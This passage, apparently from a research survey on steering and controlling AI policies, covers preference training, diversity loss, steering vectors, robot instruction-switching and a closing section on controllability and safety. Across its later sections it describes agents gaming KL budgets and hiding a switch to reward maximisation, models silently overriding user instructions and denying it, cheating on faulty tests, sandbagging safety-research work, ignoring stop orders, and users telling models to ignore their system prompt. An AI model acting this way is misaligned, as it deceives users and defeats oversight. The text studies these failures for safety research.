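π*(y|z) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y,z)/β) / Z(z)

If one signal keeps the rewards in the table and another swaps the rewards of A and B, then at β = 0.02 the policy produces A 99.7% of the time under the first signal and B 98.7% of the time under the second. When both signals are equally frequent, the mutual information between signal and response is about 0.93 bits out of a possible 1. The strong pressure that removed variety under a single reward makes the response to each signal nearly deterministic here, which control requires.

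A fixed reward can also override a signal that used to work. Suppose the reference policy produces B 90% of the time when given the signal for B, and training then rewards A by 0.1 more than B whatever the signal. At β = 0.02, the trained policy produces A 94% of the time when given the signal for B.

Ordinary preference training lies between these cases. Raters see the prompt and tend to prefer a response that follows any instruction in it, so the reward depends on that signal. But when the prompt leaves a matter open, or raters favour one side regardless of what the user asked for, the reward is effectively fixed.

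### How much variety models lose, and at which stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct versions went through fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards a program can check. RL-Zero went through only the reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

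| Version | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss therefore came from imitating example answers rather than from the DPO stage, which is preference training in the narrow sense. This was especially true of Think, whose examples came from only two teacher models. DPO removed much more from Instruct than from Think, because Instruct had more left when that stage began. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so the formula above doesn't describe it.

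Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test, 57–64% on mathematics problems, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Creative writing has no wrong answers to remove. A language model judged the trained models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the trained models' stories differed from one another far less.

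RL-Zero kept its variety but solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

A model can give less varied answers to repeated requests and still be controllable. For example, an assistant may suggest a meat dish by default but switch when the user says she is vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish loss of variety from loss of control by measuring both a model's default answers and its response to instructions. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism to collectivism, and trained models to favour one end. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer under both instructions, for example when told to put personal autonomy first and when told to put the group first.

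All three models tested were highly steerable at the start. When fine-tuned on example answers, they chose the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training went on, they came to give the favoured answer even when the prompt requested the other side. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 had the same effect, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse, as the formula predicts. The loss spread to topics absent from training. Models that answered in their own words lost steerability later.

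The models seemed to fail more often because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view than because they recognized it and didn't give it. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models whose steerability had fallen close to zero and trained them briefly to identify the matching answer for each side. Steerability rose above 90% on new questions, while the default mostly stayed where training had put it. The prompts for identifying and for following a view had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. The recovery still shows that a strong default and a working signal can coexist. The training that reduced steerability was far more one-sided than a commercial assistant's, so the experiment shows that such a loss can happen but not how large it is in deployed models.

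### Training that brings variety back

More data can correct one kind of collapse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers to the same question match for a model and for people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models were initially more varied than people, and fine-tuning reduced their variation.

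This works because imitation aims at the distribution of human answers, and more examples bring the model closer to it. Preference training aims at π*, which is concentrated even with unlimited data. The remedy there has to change the target or the model:

- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference policy finds unlikely, by just enough to make them as probable as a good response it finds likely. If A and B in the table were both good enough, B's reward at β = 0.1 would become 1.0 + 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 1.07. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.
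- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the practice of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove, and corrects for how probable each outcome already is.
- Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a mix of viewpoints that the developer sets. In a preliminary test, this moved the mix on one cultural scale closer to its target while training pushed the model to one end of another.
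- Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, don't train at all. They return a chosen range of the network's layers to the weights they had before post-training, and report substantially more variety at similar quality in three model families.

These methods restore variety but don't let anyone choose among the results. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) ties the variety to a signal with a method called MoDA, which generates six responses to each prompt, using system prompts from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Training rewards each response for its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on the original model's responses to the same prompt.

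When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the MoDA version gave 40. On a set of open-ended prompts, a measure of variety rose from 0.132 to 0.482, while the best competing method reached 0.274. Average accuracy on seven general tests, with no role in the prompt, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When the model proposed future research papers, variety hardly changed and quality fell slightly. The quality threshold was needed because, with a reward for variety alone, accuracy collapsed when the prompt included a role.

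The role numbers used for control have no predefined meaning, like the codes in skill discovery. The reward also doesn't compare responses from the same role, so a role doesn't have to behave consistently. The variety between roles can also be shallow. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title.

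### Attribute labels as the signal

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the signal a meaning from the start. Human ratings of responses already contain separate judgements of qualities such as helpfulness and humour, and SteerLM turns these into labels instead of adding them up into one reward. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied it to Llama 2, with scores from 0 to 4:

1. People rate a set of responses on each attribute.
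2. A smaller model learns to predict the ratings and labels further responses.
3. The language model trains on the labelled responses, with the scores as part of its input.
4. In an optional last step, it generates new responses and trains on those too.

The user then requests a combination of scores. This is conditioning, as in the decision transformer, but the labels come from preferences. The two approaches are closely related mathematically. If a stands for the requested scores and x for the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

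P(y|a,x) ∝ P(y|x) × P(a|x,y)

which has the form of π*, with the probability that a response has the requested scores in place of exp(r/β). Each combination of scores therefore acts as its own reward.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM as first published had no step that checked whether the model's responses had the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 adds one. It samples several responses from the first model and uses a KL loss to move the new model towards the distribution in the formula. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and had a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text was. DPO stayed much closer. The reimplementation differed from the original in several ways, so the drift may not be typical of SteerLM.

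### Several rewards with adjustable weights

Another way to keep preferences separate is to train one reward model for each objective and let the user decide how much each one counts. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) states the general form. With rewards r₁ to r_K and weights w that add up to 1, the combined reward is

r(y,w) = w₁r₁(y) + … + w_K r_K(y)

and the policy π(y|x,w) takes the weights as an input. *One Model for All* (2026) trains such a policy in a single run. It contrasts controllability, in which behaviour varies systematically with the preferences a user specifies, with alignment to one average preference that the developer fixes in advance.

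*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with different weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, received the same request for sexually explicit writing. The version with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright. The version with equal weights also refused to write anything explicit, but offered a romantic scene instead. The developers set these weights before training, so each setting needed its own model. A single policy that takes the weights as input could produce either response, and whoever sets the weights could choose between them.

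The formula for π* suggests that such a dial can be hard to use. Suppose response A scores 1 for detail and 0 for brevity, response B the reverse, and a compromise C scores 0.45 for both. If all three start out equally likely and β = 0.02, moving the weight on detail from 0.45 to 0.55 takes the policy from 99% B to 99% A. C is never the most likely response, because either A or B always has a combined reward of at least 0.5. A larger β makes the change more gradual but also makes the policy less deterministic.

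### Steering vectors trained on preferences

Preference training can also improve activation steering. Developers can compute a steering vector by averaging internal values, or train one to make example texts more likely. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, a method that instead trains the vector on pairs of responses. Each pair contains an ordinary response to a question and one that also mentions a given concept, such as apple trees. Training favours the response that mentions the concept when the vector is added, and the ordinary response when the vector's direction is removed from the network's internal values. The preference therefore depends on the signal, as in r(y,z).

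For the case with the vector added, training raises

Δ = b × (average log-probability per token of the steered response) − (average log-probability per token of the ordinary response)

The factor b is larger when the unmodified model assigns a much lower probability to the steered response than to the ordinary one. RePS has no reference policy. Wu and colleagues argue that steering is often meant to produce text the original model would hardly ever write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so keeping the policy close to the original model works against the signal. BiPO, an earlier method that uses a reference policy, scored poorly in their tests.

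The scores below are for steering vectors on AxBench. They run from 0 to 2 and combine how well a response includes the concept, how well it answers the question and how fluent it is.

| Model | Prompt | BiPO | Training on example texts | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 |
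| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS did better than the other ways of training a vector, though its advantage over training on example texts almost disappeared in the larger models. A written prompt still did better than RePS on all but the smallest model. On the smallest model, the result depended on the layer, and at layer 20 the prompt scored higher, 0.731 to 0.606.

Prompts also did better than RePS at keeping a concept out of the response, until the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. On 20 rules of the kind a system prompt might contain, system prompts then scored 0.427 for suppression on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.275 on the larger one, while RePS scored 0.870 and 0.734. The larger model was easier to turn against its system prompt because it was better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore that prompt.

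### When staying close to a predictive model is not enough

The KL penalty helps keep text fluent, and it also has a safety purpose. If the reference policy would almost never do something terrible, a policy that stays close to it should almost never do it either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024; UAI 2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail when the agent is capable and the reference policy is a model's learned prediction of what trustworthy people would do, rather than their actual behaviour.

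Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. A model that has learned from a limited record can't be sure of that, and gives the action a probability of 1%. A policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has a divergence of zero from the model and an infinite divergence from the person. A policy that always presses it is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, away from the model. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

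Their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. For each program that predicts the person well, there is another that behaves identically until some event E and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The second program needs only a few more instructions, to recognize E and to search for rewarding actions. If they take Δ bits, the predictor gives the second program at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. As long as E has never happened, no amount of data can separate the two. An agent that waits for E and then switches to maximizing reward therefore has a total divergence of at most

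Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program for something, U is the agent's objective, v is the reward level it aims for, ξ is the probability the predictor gave to everything so far, and d is a small constant.

The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the penalty at β = 0.1 would be about 69 units of reward, however long the agent kept collecting extra reward afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the remaining ones become more complex extremely slowly. The argument matters for safety if the reward is imperfect and near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for very capable agents.

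Their experiment tests part of the argument on a real model. An agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model, plays the student. The agent's reward is how positive the student's replies sound. Mixtral is also the reference policy, and the design of the agent's network keeps the agent's total divergence from it within a fixed limit for each conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing as well, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The first empty turns used much of the budget, but once the transcript contained several, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none. The agent also changed the line spacing to fit more turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget on the same strategy and partly succeeded.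 GPT-3.5 preferred the unmodified model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and in 85% with the 10-nat agent.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real teachers than from the model of them. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the budget per token was smaller, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

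A mute teacher is very different from an agent that escapes control. The experiment, which used six trained agents, shows a penalized agent amplifying a simple pattern that its reference policy failed to rule out. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are simple in general, which the theorem also requires.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and any policy within a given divergence of the cautious policy is also within that divergence of the person's policy. The cautious policy's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy at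 a practical scale.

Readers on LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. The paper concedes that its method could limit superhuman performance. One reader replied that normal behaviour may extend to new situations about as well as reward does. Another disagreed, arguing that a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognizing every step towards it as something a person might do. Another suggestion was to apply the penalty to summaries of the agent's behaviour as well as to single tokens. For example, a summary of a conversation in which the teacher never speaks would look strange, even though each empty line looks normal on its own.

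## Why do policies ignore their signal or follow the wrong one?

A policy can have every skill an instruction calls for and still not follow it. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, takes tasks that a reference model could already solve and adds instructions about how to carry them out. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the result and on its final reply but broke an instruction. Violation rates were highest for instructions about the content and format of the reply, when to ask the user for clarification, and which procedure to follow.

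Sometimes a signal never had any influence on the policy because it was redundant during training. In other cases something else outweighs it, such as other text in the input, the model's own judgement, or a cue that nobody meant as a signal. The remedy depends on the cause, and more practice at the tasks would do little to help.

### When the scene already reveals the task

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to close the oven, then asks it to put the bowl in the sink instead while its arm is still moving toward the oven. Many robot policies still close the oven, although they can do either task when asked at the start. *ReSteer* attributes this to how people record robot data. They demonstrate each task from beginning to end under a single instruction. At the start of a recording, only the instruction shows which task is coming. Once the arm is close to the oven, the camera image also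 shows the task, and in the recordings the instruction always matches the image.

The formula that Castillo and colleagues derived for pretraining explains why a network then stops using the instruction. Using a signal can lower the training loss only by as much as the signal adds to the information in the network's other inputs. To measure how much the images reveal about the task, *ReSteer* trained a simple classifier on a policy's internal representation of its camera views, taken from different moments in ten tasks. Without the instruction, the classifier identified the right task 95.8% of the time. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy leaves at most about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten tasks are equally likely and no images are available. If the training recordings are as revealing as these images, the instruction can add no more than about 0.4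 bits on average.

Most of the uncertainty is at the beginning of a run. A second test compared two runs that started from the same scene under different instructions. A classifier could not reliably tell the runs apart before the robot grasped anything, but it was almost always right afterwards.

### How often robots accept a change of instruction

To measure the consequences, *ReSteer* used ten tasks in one simulated scene. The robot begins one task, and partway through the tester replaces the instruction with one for another task. There are roughly 18,000 trials, since each of the ten tasks has nine alternatives, about 20 switching points and ten repeats of every switch. The steerability score is the share of trials in which the robot completes the new task.

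Three widely used policies scored 0.252 (OpenVLA-OFT), 0.295 (MolmoAct) and 0.403 (π₀.₅). All three succeeded more than 90% of the time when the instruction stayed the same, so they would have looked nearly perfect on a test of single tasks.

A robot may fail to switch tasks because it ignores the new instruction, or because it tries to follow it and gets stuck, for example when it is already holding a bottle. Both count as failed switches, and both occurred in the real-robot trials, where some robots carried on with the original task and others stopped making progress.

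For a pair of tasks, *ReSteer* also defines a steerability coverage ratio:

coverage = (states from which the policy can switch in either direction) / (states from which it can complete at least one of the two tasks)

A policy "can" complete a task or switch to it if it succeeds with probability at least a threshold α. If a policy can complete at least one of two tasks from 100 states and can switch both ways in 30 of them, the ratio of the second count to the first is 0.3. If the policy reacts only to the current state and instruction, it can switch to a task exactly when it can complete that task from its current state. The ratio is then the number of states from which it can complete both tasks, divided by the number from which it can complete at least one. More demonstrations of single tasks can enlarge each task's set of workable states without enlarging the overlap, so a policy can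 get better at every task without becoming easier to redirect.

### Why low mutual information rules out steering

Finding the ratio by trial takes many runs, so *ReSteer* uses the mutual information between instruction and action at a single state as a quicker indicator. It samples 32 actions under each instruction and compares them, without having the robot complete a task.

For two equally frequent instructions, this mutual information is identical to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of actions, p and q:

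JS(p,q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where m = ½(p + q)

It is 0 if the instructions lead to the same actions with the same probabilities, and 1 bit if they never lead to the same action. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the total variation distance, the measure of error used earlier for coin flips. In nats,

JS(p,q) ≥ ½ TV(p,q)²

If a successful switch requires the two distributions to differ by at least ε, every steerable state must have mutual information of at least ε²/2. The coverage ratio therefore cannot exceed the share of states that reach this minimum.

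For example, a robot heading for the oven might never turn towards the sink under the old instruction. If a reliable switch requires it to turn at least 80% of the time under the new one, ε is 0.8 and the minimum mutual information is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. A policy that turns only 10% of the time has a mutual information of 0.05 bits at that state, so the tester can rule out a reliable switch there without running a full trial.

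The proof assumes that obeying the new instruction immediately requires a different action, which isn't always true. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" both begin with picking up the bowl. Before the grasp, a perfectly obedient robot does the same thing under both, so it scores almost zero on mutual information. *ReSteer* itself reports that closely related tasks like these are among the easiest to switch between. High mutual information doesn't guarantee obedience either, as the robot that always took the opposite road showed. Some of the policies tested also responded to different instructions with different wrong movements.

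Average mutual information still worked as a rough indicator of steerability. Its correlation with the steerability score was 0.74 across policies and training methods, and above 0.9 among versions of π₀.₅.

### Teaching a robot to change course

If the recordings never show two instructions leading to different actions from the same state, the obvious fix is to add recordings that do. *ReSteer* picks states where mutual information is low, such as one where the robot is carrying a bowl to the shelf. It then finds a similar moment in a demonstration of another task, moves the arm there in a straight line, and lets the policy continue under the other task's instruction. It adds successful runs to the training data. The retrained policy then attempts more switches and learns from the ones that succeed.

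In the simulated scene, this raised the steerability score of π₀.₅ by 11 percentage points, but about half of the switches still failed. The added movements alone accounted for 8.8 of those points. Policies trained on only some of the switches improved almost as much on the others, by 3.7 points compared with 3.9, so the method may not need examples of every pair of tasks.

The gains were larger in a real kitchen with four tasks:

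| Training of π₀.₅ | Success with one instruction | Success after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 21% | 7% |
| With ordinary demonstrations from this kitchen | 90% | 33% |
| With switching examples as well | 85% | 73% |

The five switches that the paper lists individually average 40% success before the repair and 93% after it. These averages don't match the overall figures of 33% and 73%, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is large in both cases. The paper attributes the drop from 90% to 85% on single tasks to the artificial movements, which are harder to imitate than a person's. This drop may not be inevitable, since on three tasks in another simulated scene, success rose both with one instruction (from 90.3% to 97.2%) and after a switch (from 25.8% to 44.1%).

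One of the five switches directly supports the proposed cause. The released policy always succeeded at switching from closing the oven to putting the bowl on the shelf. After training on ordinary demonstrations it never succeeded, and after the repair it succeeded 80% of the time. The ordinary demonstrations had apparently taught it to ignore an instruction it had previously followed.

The policy fails here because its actions don't vary with the signal. The robot's behaviour near the oven can be completely deterministic, but the robot takes the same action for every instruction.

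### When a pattern in the conversation outweighs the instruction

A language model's training text is full of patterns that continue, so an instruction to break a pattern competes with the pattern. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests this conflict in a simple setting. A user asks the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 exchanges in which the model appears to have answered "EU", ask one more question, and check which answer the model gives.

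Some of their instructions asked for a fixed phrase like this one. Others set a real task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier answers were all in French. The table shows how often a selection of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over conversations of different lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
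| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

For most models, one or two contrary answers were enough to lower the rate for fixed phrases to 50% or less. The models' rates on fixed phrases did not correlate significantly with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, or IFBench, a test of instruction following.

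Castillo and colleagues' account of unlabelled text, in which an instruction is only one more piece of evidence, predicts this kind of failure. It can't be the full explanation, though, because Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary answers. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the Llama models did so well, but they found a clue in OLMo 3.1, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Preference training with DPO improved the model's resistance to contrary answers more than the earlier training on example answers or the later reinforcement learning did, so preference training can strengthen a signal as well as weaken it.

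Models resisted better on full tasks, and a follow-up with three models suggests that varied answers matter more than understanding the question. When the models had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", they were about as vulnerable as with a fixed phrase. They resisted at least as well as on the other full tasks when they had to write a few sentences on a set topic unrelated to the question. A likely reason is that some parts of a language model specialize in copying repeated text, and identical one-word answers are the easiest to copy. The rates for fixed phrases may therefore exaggerate the problem in ordinary conversations.

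Letting a model reason before it answers also helped. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on full tasks. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full tasks, but it sometimes reasoned correctly that it should follow the instruction and then gave the other answer.

Asking a model whether it will follow an instruction is a poor substitute for testing it. Camassa and Shiller asked each model to predict its own answer just before the last question. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but followed it 93% of the time.

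It is debatable whether all of these answers were mistakes. The user in the transcript keeps asking questions without objecting to "EU", which a person might take as a sign that it is acceptable. But the instruction explicitly covered every answer, and the user never withdrew it.

The effect also appears in more realistic settings. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put conflicting instructions into 50 scenarios in which an agent uses tools or writes files, both alone and inside ordinary material such as a 200-word operator prompt and a page of saved notes. When the operator's instruction came first, the gpt-oss models followed it in 76–85% of the bare versions but only 46–70% of the realistic ones. In the realistic versions, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive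 Instruction Following* (2026) gives a word a new meaning, adds a single sentence that uses the word, and finds that the model's response depends on how that sentence relates to the new rule.

A model that answers "EU" when told to answer "USA" fails the condition of correct meaning. It also loses variety, since it would presumably give the same answer if told to answer "EU". Determinism is unaffected and may increase as the pattern gets longer. A separate control channel, like the one in Mancelle-3B, is one possible remedy.

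### When the model substitutes its own judgement

In the experiments by Camassa and Shiller, how often models followed an instruction also depended on its content. Models told to say "I love being helpful" did so 32% of the time against a contrary pattern, but those told to say "I hate being helpful" did so only 18% of the time. They also followed the instruction more often when told to say that the earth is round than when told to say it is flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, following 87% of the instructions that agreed with the facts or with its training and 6% of those that didn't.

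A model's preferences can override an instruction even when nothing else in the conversation conflicts with it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. Each model received each request once (2,175 runs). A model could write what the user asked for, or suggest changes clearly separated from the main draft. If it weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change, the study counted a silent override.

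| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the other 11 models | 4.5% |

These percentages count runs without a complete result as having no override. Excluding those runs raises the two Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%.

The gap between the Claude models and the rest was widest in sensitive areas. The two Claude models together overrode 70.8% of legal requests, compared with 19.9% for the other models, and 66.7% of requests in one category of personnel work, compared with 5.1%. The gaps were similar in healthcare operations and financial management. This would fit a model that softens terms it treats as risky or unfair to someone, but the rates alone don't establish why the models overrode the requests.

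AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, each in a four-turn conversation. In 75.4% of these conversations, the model explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about why the overrides happened, because language models tend to agree with insistent users.

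The study's author may have a commercial interest in the result. MIT Technology Review lists a Waseem AlShikh, very probably the same person, as chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer. Writer sells large companies AI agents that run on its own language models, so it competes with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for this kind of work. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the difference between the Claude models and the others is far too large to be chance. But the count depends on what qualifies as an override. If a user asks for a one-sided contract and the model adds a standard protective clause, one lawyer might call that competent drafting and another an override. An independent replication with different requests would be more informative than further statistics on the same runs.

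Models disclose conflicts in some kinds of work. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions tasks in which the instructions conflicted with faulty tests, so an agent could cheat to pass. Claude Opus 5, a relative of the model with the highest override rate, mentioned the conflict in all 60 of its final reports, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 87% of its reports. About half of the agents that cheated still mentioned the faulty test. A low rate of hidden deviations on one type of task is therefore little reason to expect a low rate on another.

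It matters a great deal to users whether a model deviates from their instructions openly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes several ways a model may respond when told to leave ethical considerations out of its advice. It may refuse and explain its ethical reasoning, or give the advice and openly object to the restriction. It may also appear to comply while presenting the ethical considerations as matters of strategy. A user who sees a refusal or an objection can rephrase the request or choose another model. A user who receives disguised ethical considerations, or a contract whose terms the model softened without saying so, has no reason to do either.

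A silent override is a failure of correct meaning, because the document does not match the request. Variety is largely intact, since different requests still produce different documents, so a score based on mutual information would hardly register the problem. Determinism is unknown, because one run per request cannot show whether the same model would change the same contract again.

### When behaviour depends on a cue nobody chose

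A policy can also respond to a detail of the input that should make no difference, such as the stated purpose of a task. Suppose a model receives matched coding tasks, described either as research on AI capabilities or as safety research. It completes 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and 10% under the safety description, and its output never mentions that the work is worse.

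A researcher with a single task would have almost no chance of noticing the difference between completing 10% of the items and completing 16%. They would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

The controllability score I(A;Z|S) would miss it too, because the description of the work counts as part of the situation S. A separate measure has to hold the request fixed and vary the cue. If C is the cue and S′ is the rest of the situation, the quantity

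I(A;C|Z,S′)

should be zero for any cue that ought to make no difference. With both descriptions equally common, completion rates of 16% and 10% give only 0.006 bits per item. The number is tiny even though the model completes more than a third less of the work, so the completion rates themselves would be the more useful thing to report.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks a certain answer is right. On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the answer it named. If that amount were 2, an answer's probability would rise from 10% to 45%, or from 1% to 7%. A reward in preference training changes the odds of a response in the same way.

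Using a hint from a professor might be sensible, but the shift persisted when the prompt said that the source was inaccurate, and even when it explicitly warned the model not to trust the source. Social position can also act as a cue. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports simulated conversations in which AI agents with a lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests.

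In all these cases, correct meaning fails because the policy responds to something the sender didn't mean as a signal. Determinism also appears to fail for anyone who doesn't know about the cue, since the same request sometimes gets good work and sometimes poor work for no visible reason. Variety is present, but the cue controls part of it, so whoever writes the task description, the hint or the job titles controls that part, perhaps unknowingly.

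Redundant instructions are the easiest of these problems to check for, because a tester can keep the scene fixed and try a list of instructions. No comparable list exists for irrelevant cues, so a tester can run a matched comparison only for a cue that someone already suspects.

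## Is a controllable policy a safe one?

A policy that reliably follows its signal will also follow a harmful one, so controllability alone can't make a system safe. Li and colleagues argue that good behaviour isn't enough either, because a well-behaved system may not stop when told to. They want developers to treat controllability as a separate goal alongside alignment, by which they mean training a model to follow human preferences and safety rules.

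### Why a well-meaning system might not stop

Alignment in this sense shapes what a system usually does. Controllability matters when the usual behaviour is wrong and someone in charge intervenes.

A system that is trying to do what people want can still fail to stop when told to. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a person's values by watching what the person does and then acts on them. Such a system treats an order to stop as evidence about those values. It has an incentive to obey a person who always gives the best instruction, but it may ignore one who makes mistakes, or one whose values it has misjudged from the start.

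Suppose the system assigns a 99% probability to its work being helpful, and correctly assumes that the person gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. After an order to stop, the odds that the work is helpful are 99 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, or 11 to 1. The probability is still about 92%, so the system continues if stopping wrongly would be as bad as continuing wrongly. If the original 99% was a mistake, the order to stop was the person's chance to correct it, but that same mistake leads the system to disobey the order.

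Li and colleagues respond to the objection that better alignment will eventually include deference to the people in charge. They reply that alignment makes unsafe behaviour less likely, while controllability is a final safeguard when it happens anyway. This argument is persuasive as long as nobody can verify that a system is fully aligned. They concede that control has drawbacks, such as needless interruptions and refusals, but consider these acceptable when a system can do irreversible damage.

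The proposed design requires control signals to outrank ordinary instructions, stop the work in time, bind the system while it runs, stay in force over many steps and leave a record that people can inspect.

### Does ControlBench measure obedience?

Li and colleagues built ControlBench to test whether current agents yield to control. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, which include setting up lasting access to a computer, tampering with trusted software and gathering information about internal systems. They tested OpenClaw running on GPT-5.2, a model that has since been superseded. The agent could edit files, run commands and use the web inside isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. They used another language model to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had done something harmful.

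The agent failed on 63% of the tasks. The failure rate fell to 58% with publicly available safety skills, which are instructions for recognizing and avoiding unsafe operations, and to 59% with a system that selected lessons from earlier failures. On tasks about gathering internal information, the rate was at least 90% in all three settings.

Even these small improvements are uncertain. The agent without safeguards had up to 900 seconds and eight retries per task, while the others had 600 seconds and five retries, so it had more opportunity to do harm.

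It is also unclear whether the benchmark measures control. Each task is supposed to combine an objective with a control condition, such as a stop signal or a limit on permissions. But the six published examples are mostly disguised harmful requests, and none shows anyone telling the agent to stop. One asks the agent to add a key that gives permanent remote access to a computer, under the pretext of a security audit, and an agent that complies counts as uncontrollable even though it did what the user asked. Another asks for low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict, a request a system administrator might legitimately make.

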